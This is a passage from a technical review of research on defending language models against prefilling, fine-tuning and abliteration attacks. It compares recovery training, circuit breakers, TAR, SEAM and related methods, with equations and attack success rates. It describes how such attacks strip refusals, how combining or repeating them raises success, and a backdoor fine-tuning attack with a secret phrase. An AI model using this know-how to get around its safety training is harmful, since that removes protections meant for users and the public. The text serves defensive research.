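An attacker who controls the start of the answer can write far more than 40 tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. To get harmful answers that long, which safety-trained models rarely write, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train one of its models until it complied with every request. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

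After a 500-token harmful prefill, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests, 56.0% of JailbreakBench, 47.0% of HEx-PHI and 61.3% of StrongREJECT. The ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each benchmark. Recovery training still had a large effect at this depth, but the model failed to refuse about half the time.

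If the training used the original range of cut points, a 500-token prefill is five times longer than any fragment in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure deeper into the answer, which leads to an arms race between the length of the attack and the depth of the training. Training on longer fragments would require more long harmful answers and more computing, and a longer prefill could still fall outside the range.

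The researchers measured these percentages by letting the model write 50 more tokens and searching them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The percentages can't be subtracted from 100 to get an ASR, because a model that drifted into harmless text would count as failing to refuse, and a model that refused and then resumed the harmful answer would count as refusing. Qi and colleagues instead had a judge read the whole output.

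In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model that Anthropic released in 2025, refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. Zhang and colleagues still describe it as strongly protected against deep prefills compared with other models, several of which refused less than 10% of requests after only 25 tokens.

Recovery training also did little to protect Gemma against AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the request as a fluent jailbreak prompt. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 92% on the ordinary model. The jailbreak prompt stays in the context throughout the answer and may lead the model to keep complying, whereas the training examples contained only plain requests followed by the start of a harmful answer.

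The most important result for the link between the two goals is that harmless fine-tuning can greatly weaken robustness to prefilling. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca, using LoRA and a low learning rate. After 50 updates, its refusal rate under a 100-token prefill had dropped from 90% to 10%.

The two experiments measured different things, which probably explains why this result seems to contradict the good results on harmless data in the previous table. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then sent it plain requests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then prefilled its answers, which tests the joint condition that an open-weight model has to meet. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model could still refuse plain requests but no longer recover from a prefill. The experiments also used different models and datasets, so this explanation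 isn't certain.

The ability to recover may be fragile because it goes against a habit learned from ordinary training data, where an answer that starts a task goes on to finish it. Recovery examples teach the model to abandon harmful answers partway, but there are few of these examples, and they come at the end of training. Fifty updates on answers that always finish what they start may be enough to restore the old habit. A developer who adds recovery examples should therefore test with prefills both before and after fine-tuning.

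### Representation rerouting

Recovery training specifies what the model should write after a harmful start. Another approach is to disrupt the internal activations that a harmful answer depends on. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) call this circuit breaking in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their main method is representation rerouting.

The method starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other has small trainable LoRA matrices, and training changes only those. Both copies read the same harmful text, and the program compares their activations at two layers, the 10th and the 20th in these experiments. With $h_{\text{orig}}$ for the activation in the frozen copy and $h_{\text{new}}$ for the one in the trained copy, the rerouting loss is

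$$L_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h_{\text{orig}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}{\lVert h_{\text{orig}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The copies are identical when training starts, so the loss begins at 1. It reaches 0 when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, and taking the maximum with 0 stops training from pushing the angle any wider.

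A retain loss protects the rest of the model's behaviour. On harmless conversations and examples of correct refusals, it penalises the distance between the two copies' activations:

$$L_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

The total loss at step *t* of *T* is

$$L = c\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + c\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

where *c* is a constant. At the beginning all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two parts count equally.

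A model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognises a harmful request and prepares to refuse, so including the request in a training example would produce the activations for refusing, not those for helping. The researchers therefore removed the requests from many of the examples, leaving only the harmful answers. This trains the model to react to harmful content in the answer, however it got there.

That is also why the method is suited to defending against prefilling. The prefill is itself harmful text, so the model's activations can change while the model reads it. When Zou and colleagues prefilled the start of some drug-making instructions, the activations had already moved far from the original ones before the model wrote its first token. The model doesn't need to have learned to refuse at that point, and can produce incoherent text instead.

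| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR, original | ASR, after rerouting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimised input vectors in place of words | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activations shifted to suppress refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |

On Mistral-7B, prefilling success fell from 95.0% to 4.9%. The same experiments included R2D2, a Mistral model trained specifically against GCG. GCG succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, but prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time. Robustness to one attack on the input therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to prefilling, even though GCG is designed to elicit the same kind of opening that prefilling supplies.

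Zou and colleagues also tested the method on AI agents, which act by calling software functions. They forced the agents to begin their responses with the name of a harmful function, which works like a prefill. Rerouting reduced the rate of harmful calls by more than 80%.

The training lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1%, but it raised the share of ordinary user requests that Llama-3 refused from 2.2% to 6.2%. Versions trained on only one category of harm were best protected against requests in that category, so the method depends on how well the training data covers what an attacker might ask for.

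None of the attacks in this comparison trained the model. The attack in the last row of the table comes closest, because it changes the model's internal activations much as the inference-time version of abliteration does. The rerouted model withstood this attack quite well, so it had some tamper resistance, but a model that resists changes to its activations may not resist changes to its weights.

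There is a mathematical reason to doubt that training a model to withstand prefilling would also protect it against fine-tuning. If the training uses LoRA, it changes an original weight matrix *W* to *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are small matrices. Anyone who can train the model could in principle add −*BA* and recover *W*, which belongs to a model that was vulnerable to both prefilling and fine-tuning. A low-rank update that undoes the training therefore exists, but this doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

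In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, tampering recovered most of the biological knowledge that rerouting had suppressed. This result concerns knowledge rather than refusals. The best evidence on refusals comes from *TAMPERBENCH*, which also tests three related defences.

### Three related defences

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. In its general form, it solves

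$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta; x, \delta)\right]$$

where δ is a disturbance added to the activations and ε limits its size. The inner step looks for the disturbance that raises the safety loss *L* the most, and the outer step changes the weights to lower the loss under that disturbance. In principle this could cover many attacks on the input, since a jailbreak prompt or a prefill also works by changing the activations.

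Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) simulates abliteration, which deletes the internal direction that carries refusal, so that the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction.

Contrastive representation learning (CRL) extends circuit breaking. It uses a triplet loss, which compares an example *a* with a similar example *p* and a dissimilar one *n*. The standard form is

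$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

where *d* is the distance between two activations and *m* is a margin. The loss reaches 0 once the dissimilar example is farther away than the similar one by at least *m*. CRL uses this to pull the activations for different harmful requests together, so that the model can no longer tell them apart well enough to give a detailed answer. Hossain and colleagues, who built *TAMPERBENCH*, reimplemented it and found that it cut the success of GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15% to 5%.

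LAT, ReFAT, CRL and rerouting all prepare the model for unusual activations, but none of them simulates an attacker who trains the weights. TAR, a fifth defence in the benchmark, runs a short fine-tuning attack inside each step of safety training and adjusts the model so that the attacked copy stays safe.

### What TAMPERBENCH found

*TAMPERBENCH* tests these defences with stronger attacks than most developers use on their own methods. Its 21 models include five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one for each defence. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two train on harmless text, two on harmful answers, one on harmful answers in French, and three on harmful answers combined with a jailbreak prompt. The ninth optimises the vectors that represent the prompt and does not change the weights.

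Each fine-tuning attack gets 40 trials, in which a search program varies the learning rate, the number of updates (from 16 to 1,024), the prompt format and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. The program uses the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. The ninth attack runs at one fixed setting because it takes seven to eight times as much computing. The fixed setting may partly explain why this attack did less harm to the larger models than fine-tuning did.

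An automatic judge scores harm by whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The benchmark caps the loss of MMLU-Pro accuracy at a tenth to rule out attacks that leave the model useless. Without the cap, the search reduced the ReFAT model's accuracy from 40% to 0%, so its apparently harmful answers would have been of little use.

The capability test uses only 140 questions, which makes the cap imprecise. At an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so some trials may have passed or failed by chance.

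After the malicious attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of harmful requests on average. The models with rerouting, CRL, LAT and ReFAT refused about 9% to 13%. These four defences make a model harder to manipulate through its inputs or activations, but by this measure they gave almost no protection once an attacker could train it.

A defended model might comply but give worse help, which the refusal rate doesn't measure. The average harm score reflects both refusals and the quality of the help. It was 0.70 for CRL and 0.76 for the undefended model, a small benefit.

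CRL did better in an earlier version of the benchmark, where its average harm score was 0.25 lower than the undefended model's, and Hossain and colleagues considered it the leading defence of the five. But the attacks in that version used far fewer harmful examples. One kind of fine-tuning used 64, and the attacks with jailbreak prompts used 5,000 examples, of which 2% were harmful. In the revised version, these attacks use 1,350 examples, all harmful.

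The two sets of scores come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but stronger attacks probably account for much of the change. Even in the earlier version, the most damaging attack on CRL produced almost as much harm as the most damaging one on the undefended model. The defence made a typical attack less effective, but an attacker can try several and use the one that works.

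TAR was the exception, refusing 38% of requests after the malicious attacks, with an average harm score of 0.41. However, it had lost a lot of ability before the attacks, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro while the other defended models scored at least 40%. Part of that loss was due to formatting, because 22% of its responses didn't give the letter of an answer. Under a more lenient judge, it scored 24%.

A less capable model also gives less useful harmful answers, which lowers the harm score even if the model is no safer. The higher refusal rate shows that the defence did more than reduce capability, but it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain in a model as capable as the original. When Hossain and colleagues ran TAR's published code, the average harm score against five of the attacks its developers had used was 0.72, compared with 0.76 without the defence. The published model's robustness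 may therefore be hard to reproduce.

The benchmark tests all five defences on the same 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the results may differ for larger or newer models. It also doesn't include a model trained on safety recovery examples. Still, its results agree with those of Qi and colleagues in showing that training against prefilling can leave a model almost as vulnerable to fine-tuning as before. In the benchmark, the only defence with a large effect on refusals after fine-tuning was the one designed to resist fine-tuning.

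### Safe-role training

Work on prefilling has continued in 2026, often without testing robustness to fine-tuning. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose training a model to take on the character of a safe and principled person. They argue that ordinary refusal training ties safety to a few opening phrases, whereas a character could guide the whole answer.

They begin with questions that reveal character, taken from two personality tests and the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They chose these questions with the help of Bayes' rule. If *R* is a role, *Q* a question and *A* an answer, then

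$$P(R \mid Q, A) = \frac{P(A \mid Q, R)\,P(R)}{P(A \mid Q)}$$

An answer is informative about a role if that role would give it and most others wouldn't. Suppose there are ten equally likely roles, one of which is safe. If all ten would answer a factual question the same way, the answer leaves the probability of the safe role at 10%. If the safe role would give a particular answer 90% of the time and each of the others would give it 10% of the time, that answer raises the probability to 50%.

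A large language model then writes a profile of an honest, kind and competent character and answers the questions as that character. The researchers check the answers, turn them into a wider range of scenarios, add a few refusals of jailbreak prompts, and fine-tune the target model on the result. Unlike recovery training, this doesn't require examples of harmful answers that break off, so any ability to recover from a prefill would have to come from the character.

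Pang and colleagues tested four base models and two that had already been trained to follow instructions. They report much greater robustness to prefilling than ordinary refusal training gives, and fewer needless refusals. The gains were clearest on the base models and less consistent on the other two. This matters because a developer would usually apply such a method to a model that already has some safety training.

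The highlighted results cover prefilling, unfamiliar jailbreaks, needless refusals and general ability, but not fine-tuning attacks. Identity training would be an especially relevant test because, like safe-role training, it uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to give a model a new character, and it can work with very few examples. Safe-role training might make a model's character more stable, but it relies on fine-tuning being able to change a character readily, and an attacker can use fine-tuning to change it again.

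## Models trained to withstand fine-tuning, tested with prefilling

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can defend against misuse by changing the training objective, without altering the released model. A developer that publishes the weights has to harden them beforehand, which may also change how the model continues a harmful opening. In the main test of hardened models, a weak prefill had little effect on the largest model, but abliteration, which deletes the refusal direction from the weights, did far more damage.

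### Constraining the provider's fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues protected the first five tokens of the answer with a special fine-tuning loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the customer's training, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss resists change at position *t*. The gradient at each token is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

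$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\rho_t$ and the weight are both 1. A token's weight shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it was originally. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that.

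The constraint is strictest on tokens to which the original model gave a very low probability, such as the opening of a harmful answer, because their probability can grow by the largest factor. If a token's probability started at 0.5, it can at most double, so the token's weight never falls below 0.4.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three fine-tuning attacks.

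| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, with warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity examples | 79.5% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, tested with the secret phrase | 90.9% | 9.7% | 10.9% |

Every weight starts at 1, so without the warm-up, the first few updates can damage the refusals before the constraint takes effect. But a warm-up alone didn't help against training on harmful answers, so most of the protection comes from the constraint.

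The constraint reduces performance only slightly on most tasks. The model scored 50.1% on chat summaries with the constraint and 51.7% without it, and its accuracy in grade-school mathematics was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. Setting β to 2 for every token also kept the model safe, but its accuracy in mathematics fell to 2.1%.

The constraint applies only while a customer's copy of the model is training, so it doesn't change how the released model responds to a prefill. In the copy, it mainly protects the opening tokens, which a prefill would replace. Later tokens are only weakly constrained, so harmful training data can change them, and prefilling might even work better on the copy than on the original.

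Qi and colleagues also used the constrained loss to fine-tune their recovery-trained model. The attack success rate was 5.2% after training on harmful answers and 3.0% after identity training. These rates are for plain requests with no prefill, so they don't show whether the model could still recover from one.

The constraint also can't bind an attacker with a downloaded model, who can simply use the ordinary loss.

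### Hardening the weights before release

Several methods try to make a model's weights resist harmful training. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing when its internal representations are disturbed, on the theory that harmful fine-tuning disturbs them. Booster looks for weights from which a step of harmful training makes little progress. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, leaving less information for later training to use.

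Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took a more direct approach called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training. Each training step runs a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The objective is

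$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures safety after the attack, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. The second term preserves ordinary abilities. It combines the usual loss on harmless text with a penalty on changes to the activations:

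$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0} \rVert_2^2$$

where $h_{\theta_0}$ stands for the activations before this stage of training.

Computing the exact gradient for the first term would require tracing the effect of each original weight through every step of the simulated attack. This would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack's change to the weights as a constant. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The simulated attacks last 64 steps, and the program measures safety at several points during each attack.

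For refusals, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the DPO loss, so TAR trains the model to prefer a refusal even after an attack has trained it on harmful answers. But in the training data the refusal always starts at the beginning of the response, whereas in a safety recovery example it follows the start of a harmful answer.

TAR made refusals only modestly more robust to fine-tuning. After five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average ASR on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. Before any attack, TAR had already lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, from 8.1 to 6.3. In the same test, a model with representation rerouting, which protects well against prefilling, had an ASR of 84.8% after fine-tuning, higher than the undefended model's.

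Tamirisa and colleagues were more successful at keeping a model from relearning hazardous knowledge. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2% with TAR and 70.5% without it. Guessing would give 25%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreak prompts from their threat model, and the first model they released, though built to resist fine-tuning, had an unintended weakness to certain prompts. This happened because the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the hazardous material the model was supposed to lose. The weakness disappeared after the researchers cleaned the data and retrained the model.

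### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, propose a method called SEAM that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM trains the two to point in opposite directions by minimising their cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

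To see why this would deter an attacker, take one step of harmful training with learning rate η. The loss on harmless data, $L_b$, then becomes approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a\cdot g_b$$

If the gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on harmless data rises, so an attacker who trains the model to comply with harmful requests also makes it worse at harmless tasks. But the approximation holds only for small steps, and both gradients change as the weights move, so they may not stay opposed throughout an attack.

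The full objective has two more terms:

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

The unlearning term $L_{\text{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The term $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse, which also helps it keep its ordinary abilities. Minimising $L_{\text{sd}}$ directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them from how the gradients change when the weights shift slightly.

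In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from other categories. The attacks on Llama-2-7B used 1,000 harmful examples and various learning rates. The harm score comes from an automatic classifier, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Learning rate of the attack | Harm, undefended | General ability, undefended | Harm, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
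| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Stronger attacks produced a model that was neither harmful nor useful, while the weakest attack in this table narrowly succeeded by Wang and colleagues' standard, under which a model is compromised if its harm score is above 10 and its general ability is above 30.

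Prefilling involves no gradient steps, so it never triggers SEAM's self-destruction. Only the unlearning and refusal terms could make SEAM more robust to prefilling. The unlearning term might help because it makes harmful text less likely throughout the answer, but training could satisfy it partly by making the first few harmful tokens less likely.

### Prefilling the hardened models

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM with prefilling and abliteration. They argue that attackers often fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, because the model already has much of the harmful knowledge from pretraining. If so, an attack that gets past the refusals without fine-tuning could avoid these defences.

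They trained the defended models themselves, using the same public dataset for both methods. The prefill was a single generic opening that offered some ideas and began a list. For abliteration, they edited one layer at a time at three strengths, which gave 96 versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. They counted the attack as successful if any version gave a harmful answer to the request. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks, scored by an automatic judge.

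| Benchmark and defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails, undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench, undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench, undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
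| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the two attacks as raising success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On this model, prefilling alone never produced such a rise, adding at most 9 percentage points to a defended model's success rate. SEAM's rate stayed below the undefended model's on all three benchmarks. The evidence against these defences at this model size therefore comes mainly from abliteration.

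The low rates under prefilling may be due more to a weak opening than to the defences. Even the undefended model gave harmful answers to only 10% to 20% of requests after this prefill. Struppek and colleagues found that other openings can work several times as often as a generic one, and Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised prefill could do more damage. The test by Kuo and colleagues shows that two defended 8-billion-parameter models mostly resist one weak opening, which is far from enough to establish robustness to prefilling.

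Prefilling did more to some of the smaller models. This table shows the ASR on BeaverTails without and with the prefill.

| Model | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% → 30% | 5% → 14% | 4% → 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16% → 37% | 3% → 20% | 6% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% → 20% | 2% → 6% | 5% → 9% |
| Qwen, 1 to 2 billion parameters | 30% → 27% | 1% → 34% | 1% → 2% |
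| Gemma-3-1B | 6% → 20% | 7% → 16% | 5% → 4% |

Size may not be the reason, because the effect was largest at 3 billion parameters rather than at 1 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter model belongs to a different Llama release. Some figures also seem unstable, because in a second set of results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, the ASR rises from 0% to 17% instead of from 5% to 14%.

The Qwen result is the clearest sign that a defence against fine-tuning need not help against prefilling. SEAM cut the ASR on plain requests from 30% to 1%, but when the response was prefilled with one generic sentence, the ASR was 34%, slightly higher than for the undefended model.

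TAR did better, with an ASR below 10% under prefilling for every model in the table. This may be because TAR computes its loss on copies of the model that a simulated attack has already made more compliant. Making the first token of a compliant response unlikely may not reduce the loss enough on these copies, so the training may also affect later tokens.

But TAR also makes the model less capable, which could make its harmful answers less convincing to a judge. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU was 68.0% without a defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Hossain and colleagues also found a large loss of capability with TAR in *TAMPERBENCH*. On HarmBench, the model with TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of plain requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model.

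### What the abliteration results add

Abliteration changes the weights, so its success is weak evidence about robustness to prefilling. But it shows that resistance to training on harmful data is only one part of tamper resistance. TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist attackers who use gradients, which abliteration doesn't need.

The comparison with prefilling is also uneven, because abliteration was tried with 96 versions of the model and prefilling with only one opening. Kuo and colleagues measured how well fewer edits worked. Against SEAM on BeaverTails, one edit chosen at random succeeded on 4% of requests, while one chosen for its success on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58%. The 58% is still far above the 6% for prefilling, so abliteration clearly works better against this model.

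The best single edit from the separate test succeeded 6% of the time against TAR on the same benchmark, compared with 9% for the prefill. Most of abliteration's advantage there came from trying many edits. A real attacker can try many edits too, but could also try many prefills.

The abliteration results for TAR are inconsistent, especially on HarmBench. There, the main comparison gives an ASR of 33% for the full search, but the experiment with smaller numbers of edits gives 77%, and an average of 66% for 20 edits chosen at random. A full search should do at least as well as a random part of it, so 77% is more plausible if both experiments used the same model. On AdvBench, the two figures for the full search are closer, at 62% and 68%.

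A separate experiment on BeaverTails found an abliteration ASR of 83% for TAR, compared with 26% in the main table. The two figures come from different judges and different sets of requests, so they aren't directly comparable. The judge in the BeaverTails experiment may count more answers as harmful, since the undefended model's ASR was also higher there, at 99% instead of 85%. TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM in both experiments, but its ASR depends on how the researchers measured it.

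In the same experiment, Kuo and colleagues tested whether the defences withstood fine-tuning by training each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from a harmless task. The ASR was 76.6% for the undefended model, 75.8% for RepNoise, 73.4% for SEAM, 71.8% for Booster, 56.8% for Vaccine and 50.4% for TAR. Abliteration succeeded at least 79% of the time against RepNoise, Vaccine, SEAM and TAR.

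SEAM's result is surprising because Wang and colleagues had found it robust to similar mixtures. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, their undefended model had a harm score of 76.6, compared with 9.5 for the SEAM model. The two studies used different Llama models, training data and attack lengths, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Kuo and colleagues also didn't report general ability after the attack, so their result doesn't show whether the SEAM model lost its other abilities, as it was designed to.

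The experiments are weaker evidence about whether robustness to fine-tuning brings robustness to prefilling, because the SEAM model barely withstood fine-tuning and the TAR model withstood it only partly, with a considerable loss of ability. The ideal test would prefill a model that clearly withstands fine-tuning and still works well. The results do show that training a model with a fine-tuning defence doesn't reliably protect it against prefilling.

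Abliteration and prefilling can also reinforce each other. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, the ASR on BeaverTails was 20% with prefilling, 41% with abliteration and 80% with both. For the small Qwen model with SEAM, the figures were 34%, 16% and 63%. The combination was sometimes less effective than abliteration alone, as with SEAM on AdvBench at 8 billion parameters, but an attacker can try each attack alone and then combine them. A developer who tests only one attack at a time could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of releasing the weights.

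Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resists better because its activations for harmful and harmless requests stay further apart after abliteration. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional projections in which the two groups overlap less for TAR than for SEAM. But the fine-tuned models that Tian and colleagues studied complied with harmful requests even though they could distinguish them from harmless ones almost perfectly, so a clear internal distinction isn't sufficient for refusal, though it may be necessary.

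### How harmless fine-tuning affects prefilling

Fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes can make prefilling more effective. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass through Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 everyday examples. They then tested the model on 382 AdvBench requests, with and without the first four tokens of a compliant answer prefilled.

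| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, four-token prefill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 47.4% |
| after fine-tuning on Dolly | 25.5% | 78.4% |
| after fine-tuning and repair | 3.0% | 63.0% |

The prefill fixes the first four tokens, so a change in how the model opens its answers can't explain the rise from 47.4% to 78.4%. Harmless fine-tuning must also have made the model less likely to refuse after a compliant start. The damage may affect only the next few tokens, because the model could still have refused at the fifth or sixth token. Zhang and colleagues found similar damage in a recovery-trained model.

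The first row also supports the suspicion that Kuo and colleagues used a weak prefill. On AdvBench, their opening succeeded against the same undefended model only 10% of the time, compared with 47.4% for Bach and colleagues. Both openings were short and generic, so a small difference in wording may have mattered a lot. The two teams judged answers differently, but the gap seems unlikely to come from Bach and colleagues counting answers as harmful more readily, because they recorded fewer harmful answers to plain requests.

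Bach and colleagues' repair method tries to make harmful text less likely without undoing what the model learned from Dolly. It is based on the observation that mostly the same harmful texts had high or low loss after fine-tuning as before, while the pattern on ordinary text changed much more. They take this as evidence that the safety behaviour is still present in a less influential part of the weights. The evidence is indirect, because the correlation between losses before and after fine-tuning can stay high even if all the harmful texts become more likely by a similar amount.

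The method changes the weights in the direction

$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$ is the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the customer's task, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* shrinks the change where it would quickly damage the task and enlarges it where the task loss is nearly flat. Computing *H* for a whole model would be impractical, so the method approximates it from a few gradients and changes only the LoRA matrices.

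The repair undid about 93% of the damage on plain requests but only about half under prefilling. In tests that used only plain requests, the model would therefore seem almost as safe as before, even though a four-token prefill still worked nearly two times in three. One likely reason is that the repair raises the total loss on harmful text, which it can do without teaching the model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

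Other protective methods did worse. Vaccine left the rate on plain requests at 21.3%. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, which restrict the directions in which fine-tuning can move the model, reduced it to 11.0% and 8.1%. Models protected by these three methods all remained more vulnerable to prefilling than the repaired model. Bach and colleagues also found that their repair made a Qwen model safer under random changes to its weights, but an attacker who fine-tunes a model chooses the changes deliberately.

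## Post-training methods that aim at both

Training against either prefilling or fine-tuning attacks gives limited protection against the other, so researchers have combined defences and looked for single training objectives that might cover both. Several of these methods reduce the success rate of prefilling attacks to almost zero, but most of the newer ones were tested only with harmless fine-tuning data, or with no fine-tuning at all. The defences that work best after harmful fine-tuning must be run by the provider, so they can't protect weights that anyone can download.

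### Combining two defences

Qi and colleagues tried the most direct combination on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening (recovery training), then ran three fine-tuning attacks on it using the constrained loss, which resists changes to the first five tokens. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests. All these runs began with a warm-up.

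| Fine-tuning data | Recovery training alone | Constrained loss alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful answers | 51.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity examples | 37.0% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, tested with the secret phrase | 83.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

The combination did no better than the constraint alone against harmful answers or the backdoor. The slight increases in ASR are probably noise, since the backdoor result for the constraint alone had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points over three runs. Adding recovery training helped only against identity training, where it cut the ASR by more than half.

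Identity examples contain no harmful content, so a model fine-tuned on them may keep some of its ability to recover and stop harmful answers that the constraint fails to prevent. Fine-tuning on complete harmful answers also changes the model's behavior on later tokens, which the constraint hardly protects.

These rates do not show whether the fine-tuned copies could still recover from a prefill. A company can use the combination only if it trains the model itself and controls the loss and learning rate in every later fine-tuning run.

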